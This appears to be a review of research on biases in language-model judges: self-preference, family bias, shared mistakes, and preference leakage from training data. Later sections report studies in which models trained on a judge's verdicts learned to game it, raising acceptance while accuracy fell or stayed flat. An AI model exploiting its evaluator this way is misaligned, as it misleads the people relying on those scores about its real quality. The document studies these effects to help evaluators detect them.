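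Ranking is another way to remove leniency, since a judge that has to put eight answers in order can't rate them all highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shuffled and didn't show which model wrote them. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven.

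On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The average places in the table below are calculated from the study's published win rates and rank differences.

| Judge | Its answers' place, other judges | Its answers' place, own verdict | Difference | Rivals it ranked below itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | 93.7 |
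| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 99.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 59.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 18.8 |

The last column shows why win rates alone are a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly every rival, but the other judges also put it first overall. The Qwen models seldom ranked themselves above a rival, yet they placed their own answers higher than any other judge did.

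A judge has less room to favour its own answers when other judges already rank them highly. Other judges placed Opus's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by one place at most, and it raised them by 0.97. Its bias therefore looks moderate partly because of this limit. GPT-5.6 Sol had more room, and moved its own answers from the middle of the list to near the top.

The judges also gave each answer a mark from 0 to 5, and the marks seem to contradict the ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of rivals but marked them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, probably because it marks everyone strictly. Comparing raw marks without adjusting for each judge's strictness would suggest that Terra is biased against itself.

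Family bias was about as large. Judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's verdicts on itself, so it can't show on its own whether a sibling shares the preference. Combined with the 1.22 figure, and assuming the family average weights both judges equally, it suggests that an answer gains roughly 1.4 places when its author is the judge and 1.2 when the author's sibling is. On that estimate, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Terra to avoid self-preference would remove very little of the bias.

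These results use the other judges as the standard, and those judges may be wrong. If Sol's assessment of a treatment differs from that of the other seven models, Sol will write answers that reflect its assessment and then rank them highly. This counts as bias even if the assessment is correct. The study's comparison with physicians' judgments is not yet complete.

### Using people as the standard

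Human ratings avoid that problem, but people and judge models use rating scales differently. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, handle this with a regression. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained annotators rated each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, and the nine models rated them as well. In simplified form, the regression is

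$$\text{judge's score} = \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \text{error}$$

S is the average human rating, δ_j is the judge's leniency, and β_j measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. The terms in square brackets equal 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. γ_j is self-preference and λ_F is family bias. The full version also has a term for each quality being rated. If β_j is 0.8, γ_j is 0.25 and leniency is zero, the judge gives an answer that people rate 0.5 a score of 0.40 when another model wrote it and 0.65 when the judge wrote it.

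The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than others, mainly when rating whether an answer stuck to its source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02, so a bias of that size could decide which ranked first.

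The main weakness is the human ratings. If annotators overlook a real difference in quality, the regression cannot attribute it to S and may count it as self-preference. This is most likely with strong models such as GPT-4o, whose answers may be better in ways that annotators miss. Style causes a similar problem, because a judge that writes long answers and favours them more than people do will appear to prefer its own answers.

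Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested both possibilities. Their estimates barely changed when they added a term for length, and the pattern was similar when they replaced the human ratings with ratings from other models. Length is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the checks don't rule out a preference for some other feature of style.

### Using questions with right answers

Mathematics, factual questions and programming offer a firmer standard, because a researcher can check which answer is correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, and looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

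Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right 96.6% of the time. For the two strongest judges, the figure was between 81% and 89% on the factual and programming questions. Models that solved more problems were also better at judging them, and the correlation between the two abilities ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

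Yet when Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and its opponent got it right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. The two results are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 96 of 100 cases. If it prefers its own answer in all 96 of those cases and in three of the other four, then 96 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, about 97%, even though it chose its own answer in three of the four cases where that answer was wrong.

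The 86% is the more worrying number for someone comparing fine-tuned models, because a judge that favours its own mistakes will also tend to approve of the same mistakes in another model's answers. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the problem, especially in models trained to reason.

### Does the judge favour itself, or is the question too hard?

A judge that got a problem wrong will often have trouble recognising the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Some of its votes for its own mistakes may therefore be confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The opponent's correct answer stayed the same. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

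$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own inferior answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's inferior answer})$$

They applied this correction to the set-ups of four earlier studies. On average, it removed 89.6% of the self-preference that those set-ups measured. Only 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset still showed statistically significant self-preference.

"Measured self-preference" here is the whole probability that a judge gives to its own inferior answers. A judge that chooses at random scores 50%, and the correction rightly removes all of it. The 89.6% is therefore an average share of probability, and it doesn't mean that 89.6% of judges are unbiased. The conference's lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes it as a share of "reported instances", which differs from the claim in the paper's main text.

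The average also hides a pattern that matters for choosing a judge. These are the results for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on AlpacaEval prompts, always against answers from Llama-3.1-70B:

| Judge | Probability for own inferior answer (%) | For another model's inferior answer (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
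| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8 | 32.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | +11.9 |

The smallest judges are guessing, and larger ones get better at rejecting inferior answers, but they improve faster on other models' answers than on their own. The 32B model looks like the least biased judge in the table before the correction and the most biased after it. The self-preference that remains is in the large models, where it does the most harm because evaluators mostly use large models as judges.

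AlpacaEval prompts have no right answers, so a majority vote of three unrelated models decided which answers were inferior. But a 32B model's answer may have lost narrowly while the substitute lost badly, in which case a fair judge would prefer the 32B model's answer. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results using only substitutes from models of similar overall ability, so this is less likely to explain the whole difference.

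Other results weaken earlier claims. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. Reasoning before the verdict also no longer helped consistently, and some Qwen judges showed more self-preference when they reasoned first.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares only answers of about equal quality. Two strong models scored every answer, and a pair counted as equal if the scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. A judge also had to pick the better answer in at least 80% of clear-cut cases, so that one guessing at random would not appear fair. Across 20 models, the more capable ones did not favour their own answers less, and sometimes favoured them more. This fits the trend in the Qwen judges, and together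 the two studies are strong evidence against assuming that the most capable judge is the fairest.

### What could cause it

One proposed cause is that judges recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that a model's preference for its own text rose linearly with its ability to identify that text, and that fine-tuning could make recognition nearly perfect. Later evidence is less favourable to this explanation. The early work relied on news summaries, where the correction for hard questions turned GPT-4's self-preference negative. And when Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each medical answer, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. If recognition were the main cause, naming the author should have increased the bias, unless the judges could already identify the author. Either way, hiding names from judges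 does little to reduce the bias.

Familiarity is a simpler explanation. A language model writes by choosing words that it considers likely, so its own text rarely surprises it. Researchers measure this surprise with perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to the i-th of n tokens. If it gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and more predictable text scores lower. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did.

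If judges favour text because it is familiar, they need not recognise it as their own. Familiarity would also explain family bias, because models with similar training assign high probability to similar text. The preference would extend to any model that learned to write like the judge, which is one route to preference leakage (see the next section).

Judges may also favour models that share their mistaken beliefs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much two models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, removes the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

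$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, and c_exp is the probability for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Suppose there are four options and both models give the correct one a probability of 0.7 on average. Unrelated models would both be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and would make the same mistake with probability 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.03, so c_exp is 0.52. If the models agree with probability 0.64, CAPA is 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. As with Cohen's kappa, zero means chance agreement.

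Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because better models are also more similar to good judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained significant for every judge.

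In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge had ranked the weaker model higher.

A judge that has learned a false claim will mark that claim as correct in another model's answer, so it favours answers that share its mistakes. This should matter most on factual and technical prompts, and less on a request to draft a friendly email, where style probably counts for more. Many leaderboards keep the judge out of the ranking, but that isn't enough to remove the bias, because a model from another developer can still share many of the judge's mistakes. Judges can also share mistakes with each other, which limits what a panel can add.

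### When the judge also wrote the baseline answers

In most of these studies, the judge scores its own model's answers alongside those of several other models. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline that every other model is compared with, so any self-preference lowers all their scores.

The logistic formula from AlpacaEval's length correction shows what this would do. If θ is a challenger's strength relative to the baseline and b is the judge's preference for its own answers, then

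$$P(\text{challenger wins}) = \text{logistic}(\theta - b)$$

If the judge's bias toward the baseline, b, is 0.4 in log-odds (an invented value), a challenger exactly as good as the baseline scores 40% instead of 50%. One that should score 80% gets 73%, and one that should score 20% gets 14%. The length correction does not remove this bias from the score.

If b is the same for every challenger, their order doesn't change, but one that scores 48% may well be better than GPT-4 Turbo.

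b is unlikely to be the same for every model. GPT-4o is from the same family as the judge, so family bias could offset some of its loss, but it wouldn't help a Llama or Gemma model. Yin and colleagues' leaderboard fits this pattern, since only the OpenAI models did worse when Qwen2-72B replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 Turbo also gave the untrained Gemma a lower score than any other judge did. But GPT-4 Turbo differs from the other judges in more than having written the baseline answers, so the scores can't show how large b is. A direct test would keep GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and replace the baseline with equally good answers from another developer's model.

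Arena-Hard has a milder version of the problem. In version 0.1, the judge is from the same model family as the baseline that answers are compared with, so family bias could lower every score. On the hard prompts of version 2.0, GPT-4.1 shares a family with the baseline but Gemini 2.5, the other judge, does not. A model could therefore score lower with GPT-4.1 even if the two judges would rate its answers equally without this bias.

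## How training ties a model to a judge

A fine-tuned model can have closer ties to a judge than its name suggests. If a Mistral model is fine-tuned on thousands of GPT-4o's answers, it picks up some of GPT-4o's habits, and GPT-4o may then overrate the model's answers even though it didn't write them. A model can also be trained on a judge's verdicts, which gives its answers more of whatever that judge overrates.

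### Learning from text the judge wrote

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied student models, which learn from another model's answers. Preference leakage occurs when a judge is related to the model that wrote a student's training data and therefore rates the student higher than an equally capable, unrelated judge would.

The judge and the data's author can be related in three ways:

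- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers either fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on that model's outputs. The judge can be the ancestor or the descendant.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They trained a copy of Mistral-7B and a copy of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, which gave six student models. They started from the pre-trained versions because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's text.

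Students built on the same model were then compared with each other, instead of with the benchmarks' usual baselines, on the prompts of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The judges were the models that had written the students' training data.

The preference leakage score (PLS) compares each judge's win rate for its own student with the average of the two judges' win rates for that student:

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

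Here W_ij is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%. Each student's average is then 50%. Its own judge rates it 10 points above that average, so the score is 10 / 50, or 20%.

A real case is less symmetrical. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% and Gemini's student 44.9%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o's student 36.8%. The two fractions, 9.15 / 45.95 and 9.15 / 54.05, average 18.4%. When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the number of points by which the judges disagree about either student, here 18.3.

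| Student | Data sources and judges | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1 | 18.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 21.9 |
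| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

This gap between judges is far larger than most differences that papers on fine-tuning report. The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. When Li and colleagues reworded the judges' instructions, the Arena-Hard figure rose from 28.7% to 38.7%. In significance tests on Arena-Hard, scores were clearly above zero for every pair that included Gemini, but never for GPT-4o with Llama-3.3.

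The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 don't show that either judge is unbiased, because the two may share a preference. If both gave GPT-4o's student 60%, the score would be zero even if an unbiased judge would give the student only 50%.

Human ratings can separate the two possibilities. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and Li and colleagues checked the judges' verdicts against the majority view. Gemini showed the most bias towards its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama-3.3. GPT-4o therefore seems to have some bias that its comparison with Llama-3.3 didn't reveal, although 100 questions are too few to say how much.

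### How close the relation has to be

Li and colleagues varied the relation using Mistral students and GPT-4o and Gemini as the pair of judges. That pair had the most leakage, so the figures are probably higher than they would be for a typical pair.

| What the student learned from | Average leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| The judges' own answers | 23.6 |
| Answers from a model that had learned from the judges' answers, to new prompts | 22.3 |
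| The same, to the original prompts | 19.3 |
| Answers from the judges' close relatives | 8.9 |
| Answers from the judges' more distant relatives | 2.8 |

The second and third rows describe inheritance, in which a Mistral model learned from a judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a second Mistral model. The second model never saw the judge's text, yet leakage was almost as strong. An evaluator who checks only who wrote the latest dataset would miss this link to the judge.

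In the family tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the data, and related models judged. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the closely related judges, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the distantly related ones. Part of the drop to 2.8% may come from poor judging, since GPT-3.5's strong order bias would hide some of the leakage.

Many real training sets mix sources. Li and colleagues replaced part of the 30,000 examples with human-written data or with answers from various other models, leaving between 10% and 70% from the original source. Leakage rose with that share and did not disappear below any threshold.

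Student size had a weaker effect. In the Llama 3 family, the average score fell from 26.8% for a 1B student to 23.4% for an 8B student, and in Qwen 3 it fell from 31.8% at 0.6B to 25.6% at 14B. The pattern was less regular in Qwen 2.5, where the score peaked at 35.4% at 3B. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting, which a related judge would recognize.

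The training method made a much bigger difference. The 23.6% score came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the judge's answers. To compare this with DPO, the researchers first trained the student on human-written data, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between two answers to each prompt and trained the student on those choices. The score fell to 5.2%. When the student was shown four of the judge's answers in the prompt but not trained on them, the score was −2.7%.

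### Why leakage is hard to remove

When asked whether an answer came from a student model trained on their own data, the judges were right between 41% and 53% of the time, which is about chance. A small text classifier identified which of the three sources a student was trained on in 82.4% of cases, where guessing would give 33%. The students' answers therefore carry clear traces of their source, and a judge may respond to those traces without identifying them.

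Style and format account for part of the effect. Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing format cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. The score fell less for Llama-3.3 and Gemini, staying above 14% in every case. Rewriting may also make all answers sound more like Qwen, so these figures don't cleanly isolate each feature's effect.

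Leakage also depended on the task. It was lowest on mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, and higher on writing and programming.

To test remedies, the researchers used comparisons with human verdicts that included answers from models related to GPT-4. They measured "error bias", the difference between GPT-4's error rates in the two directions, for which zero is ideal:

| Remedy | Error bias |
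|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| A correction fitted to similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy helped much. It requires a separate set of suitable comparisons to estimate the bias, and an evaluator with such a set could also use it to choose a better judge.

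Leakage does not appear in every study. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using examples that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote. To look for leakage, they increased the training set from 1,000 to 3,800 examples and checked whether one judge family's scores rose faster than the others'. None of their five judges met the criterion for bias towards the source of the data. But the test had only 200 scenarios, and its training sets were at most about a tenth the size of Li and colleagues'. The judges also scored each answer separately, on scales with few levels, which may leave less room for style to affect the scores.

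### Training on a judge's verdicts

Training on a judge's verdicts can also lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's errors. This is most visible in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps writing new answers for the judge to score and so has many chances to find those errors.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 36 of the right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, for an acceptance rate of 54%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, the judge might accept 54 of them. The acceptance rate would then be 90%, although the model still solves 40 problems.

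*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 4B model on a judge's verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a control experiment using DPO, rewarding answers that the judge accepted raised the judge's scores without improving accuracy, while rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by three points without inflating the judge's scores.

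The low leakage score for DPO in Li and colleagues' experiment does not contradict this. That score misses errors the two judges share, whereas the mathematics study compared verdicts with known answers.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, repeated the test with judges of different sizes. The table shows a 0.5B model's results on 200 unseen problems before and after 150 steps of training:

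| Training judge | Answers the judge accepts (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 → 91 | 33 → 11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |

Larger judges were more robust within each family, but size didn't predict robustness well across families. OLMo-2 7B accepted 94% of the final answers, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 58%. The small model didn't clearly improve when trained on the correct answers either, so the judges' rewards don't explain its failure to improve. However, its accuracy fell sharply only when it was trained with those rewards, which suggests that they caused the falls.

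A model can learn to exploit a judge even when the judge gives several verdicts on each answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, using the average of eight verdicts from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. In their basic set-up, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

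How soon a model starts exploiting a judge's weakness depends on how easy the weakness is to discover during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Training led to the exploitation of six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but not the other two. A short training run may therefore end before the problem appears.

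### The study of reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested whether a judge that reasons at length is harder to exploit, using general chat prompts without an answer key. Its "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, some directly and some after writing out their reasoning. They used these smaller judges to train three models of 4B to 8B parameters, then had gpt-oss-120b score the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

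All the models eventually earned high scores from the judges used to train them. When those judges didn't reason, the models' scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then collapsed. A larger non-reasoning judge only delayed the collapse.

With 4B and 8B judges that did reason, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly at first and much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to produce outputs that judges rate far above their quality. Changing the gold-standard judge's instructions to target this pattern did not fix the scores.

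Scores were also inflated on Arena-Hard v2.0, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained with a 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. A second version, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's much stronger o3. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that a small model had caught up with the best models of 2025.

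Judges are ordinarily checked by comparing their scores with gold-standard scores on typical answers. Agreement was 87.8 out of 100 for the 14B judge that didn't reason and 89.3 for the 8B judge that did, yet training with them led to very different results. Agreement on typical answers shows little about how a judge will score answers that training has fitted to its weaknesses.

GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but it isn't a fully independent check. OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, whose scores and written reasoning shaped the training judges. The Arena-Hard result therefore shows that a weakness can carry over to a new judge and benchmark, but not that a judge from another developer would have made the same mistake.

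### How far a held-out judge helps

A held-out judge is a good remedy for preference leakage. Leakage inflates a student model's scores because the student's habits resemble the judge's, and an unrelated judge is less likely to reward that resemblance. A held-out judge is less dependable when the model was trained on a judge's verdicts, because many judges may share the weakness that the model learned to exploit.

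Wang tested this directly by having Llama-3.2-3B rescore wrong answers that models had learned to produce under Qwen judges. A score of 0 means that Llama accepted no more wrong answers than before training, and 1 means that it accepted all of them. Answers that the weakest Qwen judge had accepted scored 0.05 and −0.18, so Llama was hardly affected. Answers that the two stronger judges had accepted scored between 0.07 and 0.36. One plausible reason is that a stronger judge rejects the crude errors, and the remaining errors are hard for other models to spot too.

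Judges can also share priorities. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had three OpenAI judges and one from Anthropic rate answers on style, correctness and other qualities, as well as overall. For all four, a model's style rating predicted its overall rating almost perfectly. This could partly be because a judge's overall view of an answer affects its style rating. The results of a separate test, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, are harder to explain this way. Putting a factual error into every answer cut a model's score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic cut it by 96%. Replacing one such judge with another won't reveal that a model has learned to give polished but incorrect answers.

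A new judge can also repeat an old judge's mistakes because it follows the same instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on medical and scientific questions with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the judge's verdicts. When the training judge was the weak GPT-4o mini, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both training judges and GPT-5.4 are from OpenAI. An error counted only if all three panel members rejected the criterion, so any bias in GPT-5.4 toward OpenAI judges would make these figures too low.

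In the run with the stronger training judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the list of criteria. When the same panel compared the answers without the list, it preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The panel missed this decline with the list because the list mostly rewarded completeness and gave too little weight to the other qualities.

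A favorable verdict from a held-out judge is therefore stronger evidence of quality for a model that learned from another model's text than for one trained at length on judges' verdicts. In the second case, researchers also need evidence that doesn't depend on a judge model's preferences, such as accuracy on questions with known answers or human reviews of a sample of outputs.

### A checklist for held-out judges

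A judge is not held out if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Did it write any of the tested model's training data? This includes data from earlier stages, such as the training of the chat model from which the researchers started.
- Did the author of the training data learn from the judge? Leakage was almost as strong at one remove.
- Did it score, rank or filter answers for training? Scores count even if the judge wrote nothing that the model saw. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored a student's lists of invented syllables or numbers. In 17 of 46 usable set-ups, this measurably shifted the student's own preference towards that animal, though only slightly.
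- Did a smaller judge or reward model learn from its verdicts and then supply the feedback? This was the position of gpt-oss-120b in the study of reasoning judges.
- Did the researchers use its scores to choose the training settings or the final version of the model? Picking the best of 20 versions by a judge's score is also a way of optimising for that judge.

A judge that passes may still be too close to the model, so three further checks are useful:

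- Does it share a developer with the tested model, the author of the data or the source of the feedback? *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on custom tasks, drops every judge from the tested model's developer. That rule prevents family bias, but it would still let GPT-4o judge a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o's answers.
- Does it follow the same scoring instructions as the training judge? If so, it may miss whatever those instructions leave out.
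- Is the training history public? Developers often don't disclose it, and then the most a paper can claim is that there is no known link. Even a careful separation has limits. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses different models for training and evaluation, but concedes that the two probably learned from some of the same web text.

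As an example, take a Mistral-7B model that learned from GPT-4o's answers and then from preferences supplied by Llama-3.3-70B:

| Candidate judge | Held out? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | It wrote the training answers |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | It supplied the preferences |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Only in the narrow sense | It is a close relative of GPT-4o |
| Mistral Large | Only in the narrow sense | It shares a developer with the tested model |
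| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, as far as is known | It has no known link to the model, the data or the feedback |

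## Self-feedback against cross-model feedback: the SAO experiment

The self-trained models on Yin and colleagues' leaderboard came from Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), a method published in October 2025. In SAO, a model writes prompts, answers them and chooses the better answers. Most of the study's tests used Gemma-2-9B-it. In one variant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose the better answers instead of Gemma, and three additional judges then scored both versions. The comparison tests whether a model trained on its own preferences improves or only scores higher with particular judges.

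### How SAO builds its training data

Each prompt starts from a persona, a short description of a person, drawn at random from the public collection Persona Hub. The model guesses what this person might ask a chatbot to do. For "a newly hired general counsel at TurpCo Industries", it wrote a request for a report on the company's main legal risks in the next fiscal year. It then wrote two answers, one laid out as a report and one as a letter, and ranked the letter higher.

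Each persona supplies only one prompt, which keeps the prompts varied. Using personas reduced the share of repeated prompts from 45.7% to 0.7%. Without them, the most common repeats asked for a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*.

The instructions for choosing an answer list four criteria: relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity. The model can't declare a tie between the two answers. The paper doesn't mention showing each pair in both orders, so order bias probably decided some of the choices.

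SimPO then trains the model on the chosen and rejected answers. The main model learned from 60,000 pairs, but most of the comparisons below used 10,000.

### Replacing Gemma's choices with Llama's

To separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the choices, Yin and colleagues trained Gemma on four sets of data. Gemma wrote the prompts for all four, while the answers and the choices came from either Gemma or Llama. Qwen2-72B judged the trained models:

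| Author of the answers | Source of the feedback | LC (%) | WR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | – | 56.5 | 39.3 |
| Gemma | Llama | 58.4 | 34.4 |
| Llama | Llama | 59.3 | 34.4 |
| Llama | Gemma | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 70.3 | 74.1 |

Which model made the choices mattered far more than which model wrote the answers. Replacing Llama's choices with Gemma's raised the raw win rate by 38 to 40 points and the length-controlled win rate by 8 to 12. Changing which model wrote the answers moved the raw win rate by at most 1.3 points and the length-controlled one by at most 3.

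When Gemma was trained on Llama's choices between its answers, its raw win rate fell below the untrained model's, although its length-controlled score rose slightly. Shorter answers would produce this pattern. The paper doesn't report answer lengths on AlpacaEval, but the length correction usually favours shorter answers. It adds 17 points to the untrained model's score and 24 to the score of the model trained on Llama's choices, but subtracts 4 from the score of the model trained on its own choices. So Gemma's choices probably made its answers longer, and Llama's made them shorter.

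### Feedback from GPT-4o and other sources

Yin and colleagues also tried several other ways to choose between the answers, again with Qwen2-72B as the judge. One was ArmoRM, a small model built for scoring answers.

| Feedback source | LC (%) | WR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 70.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 63.4 | 52.8 |
| ArmoRM | not reported | 41.4 |
| Random choice | not reported | 8.8 |
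| Always the shorter answer | not reported | 3.3 |

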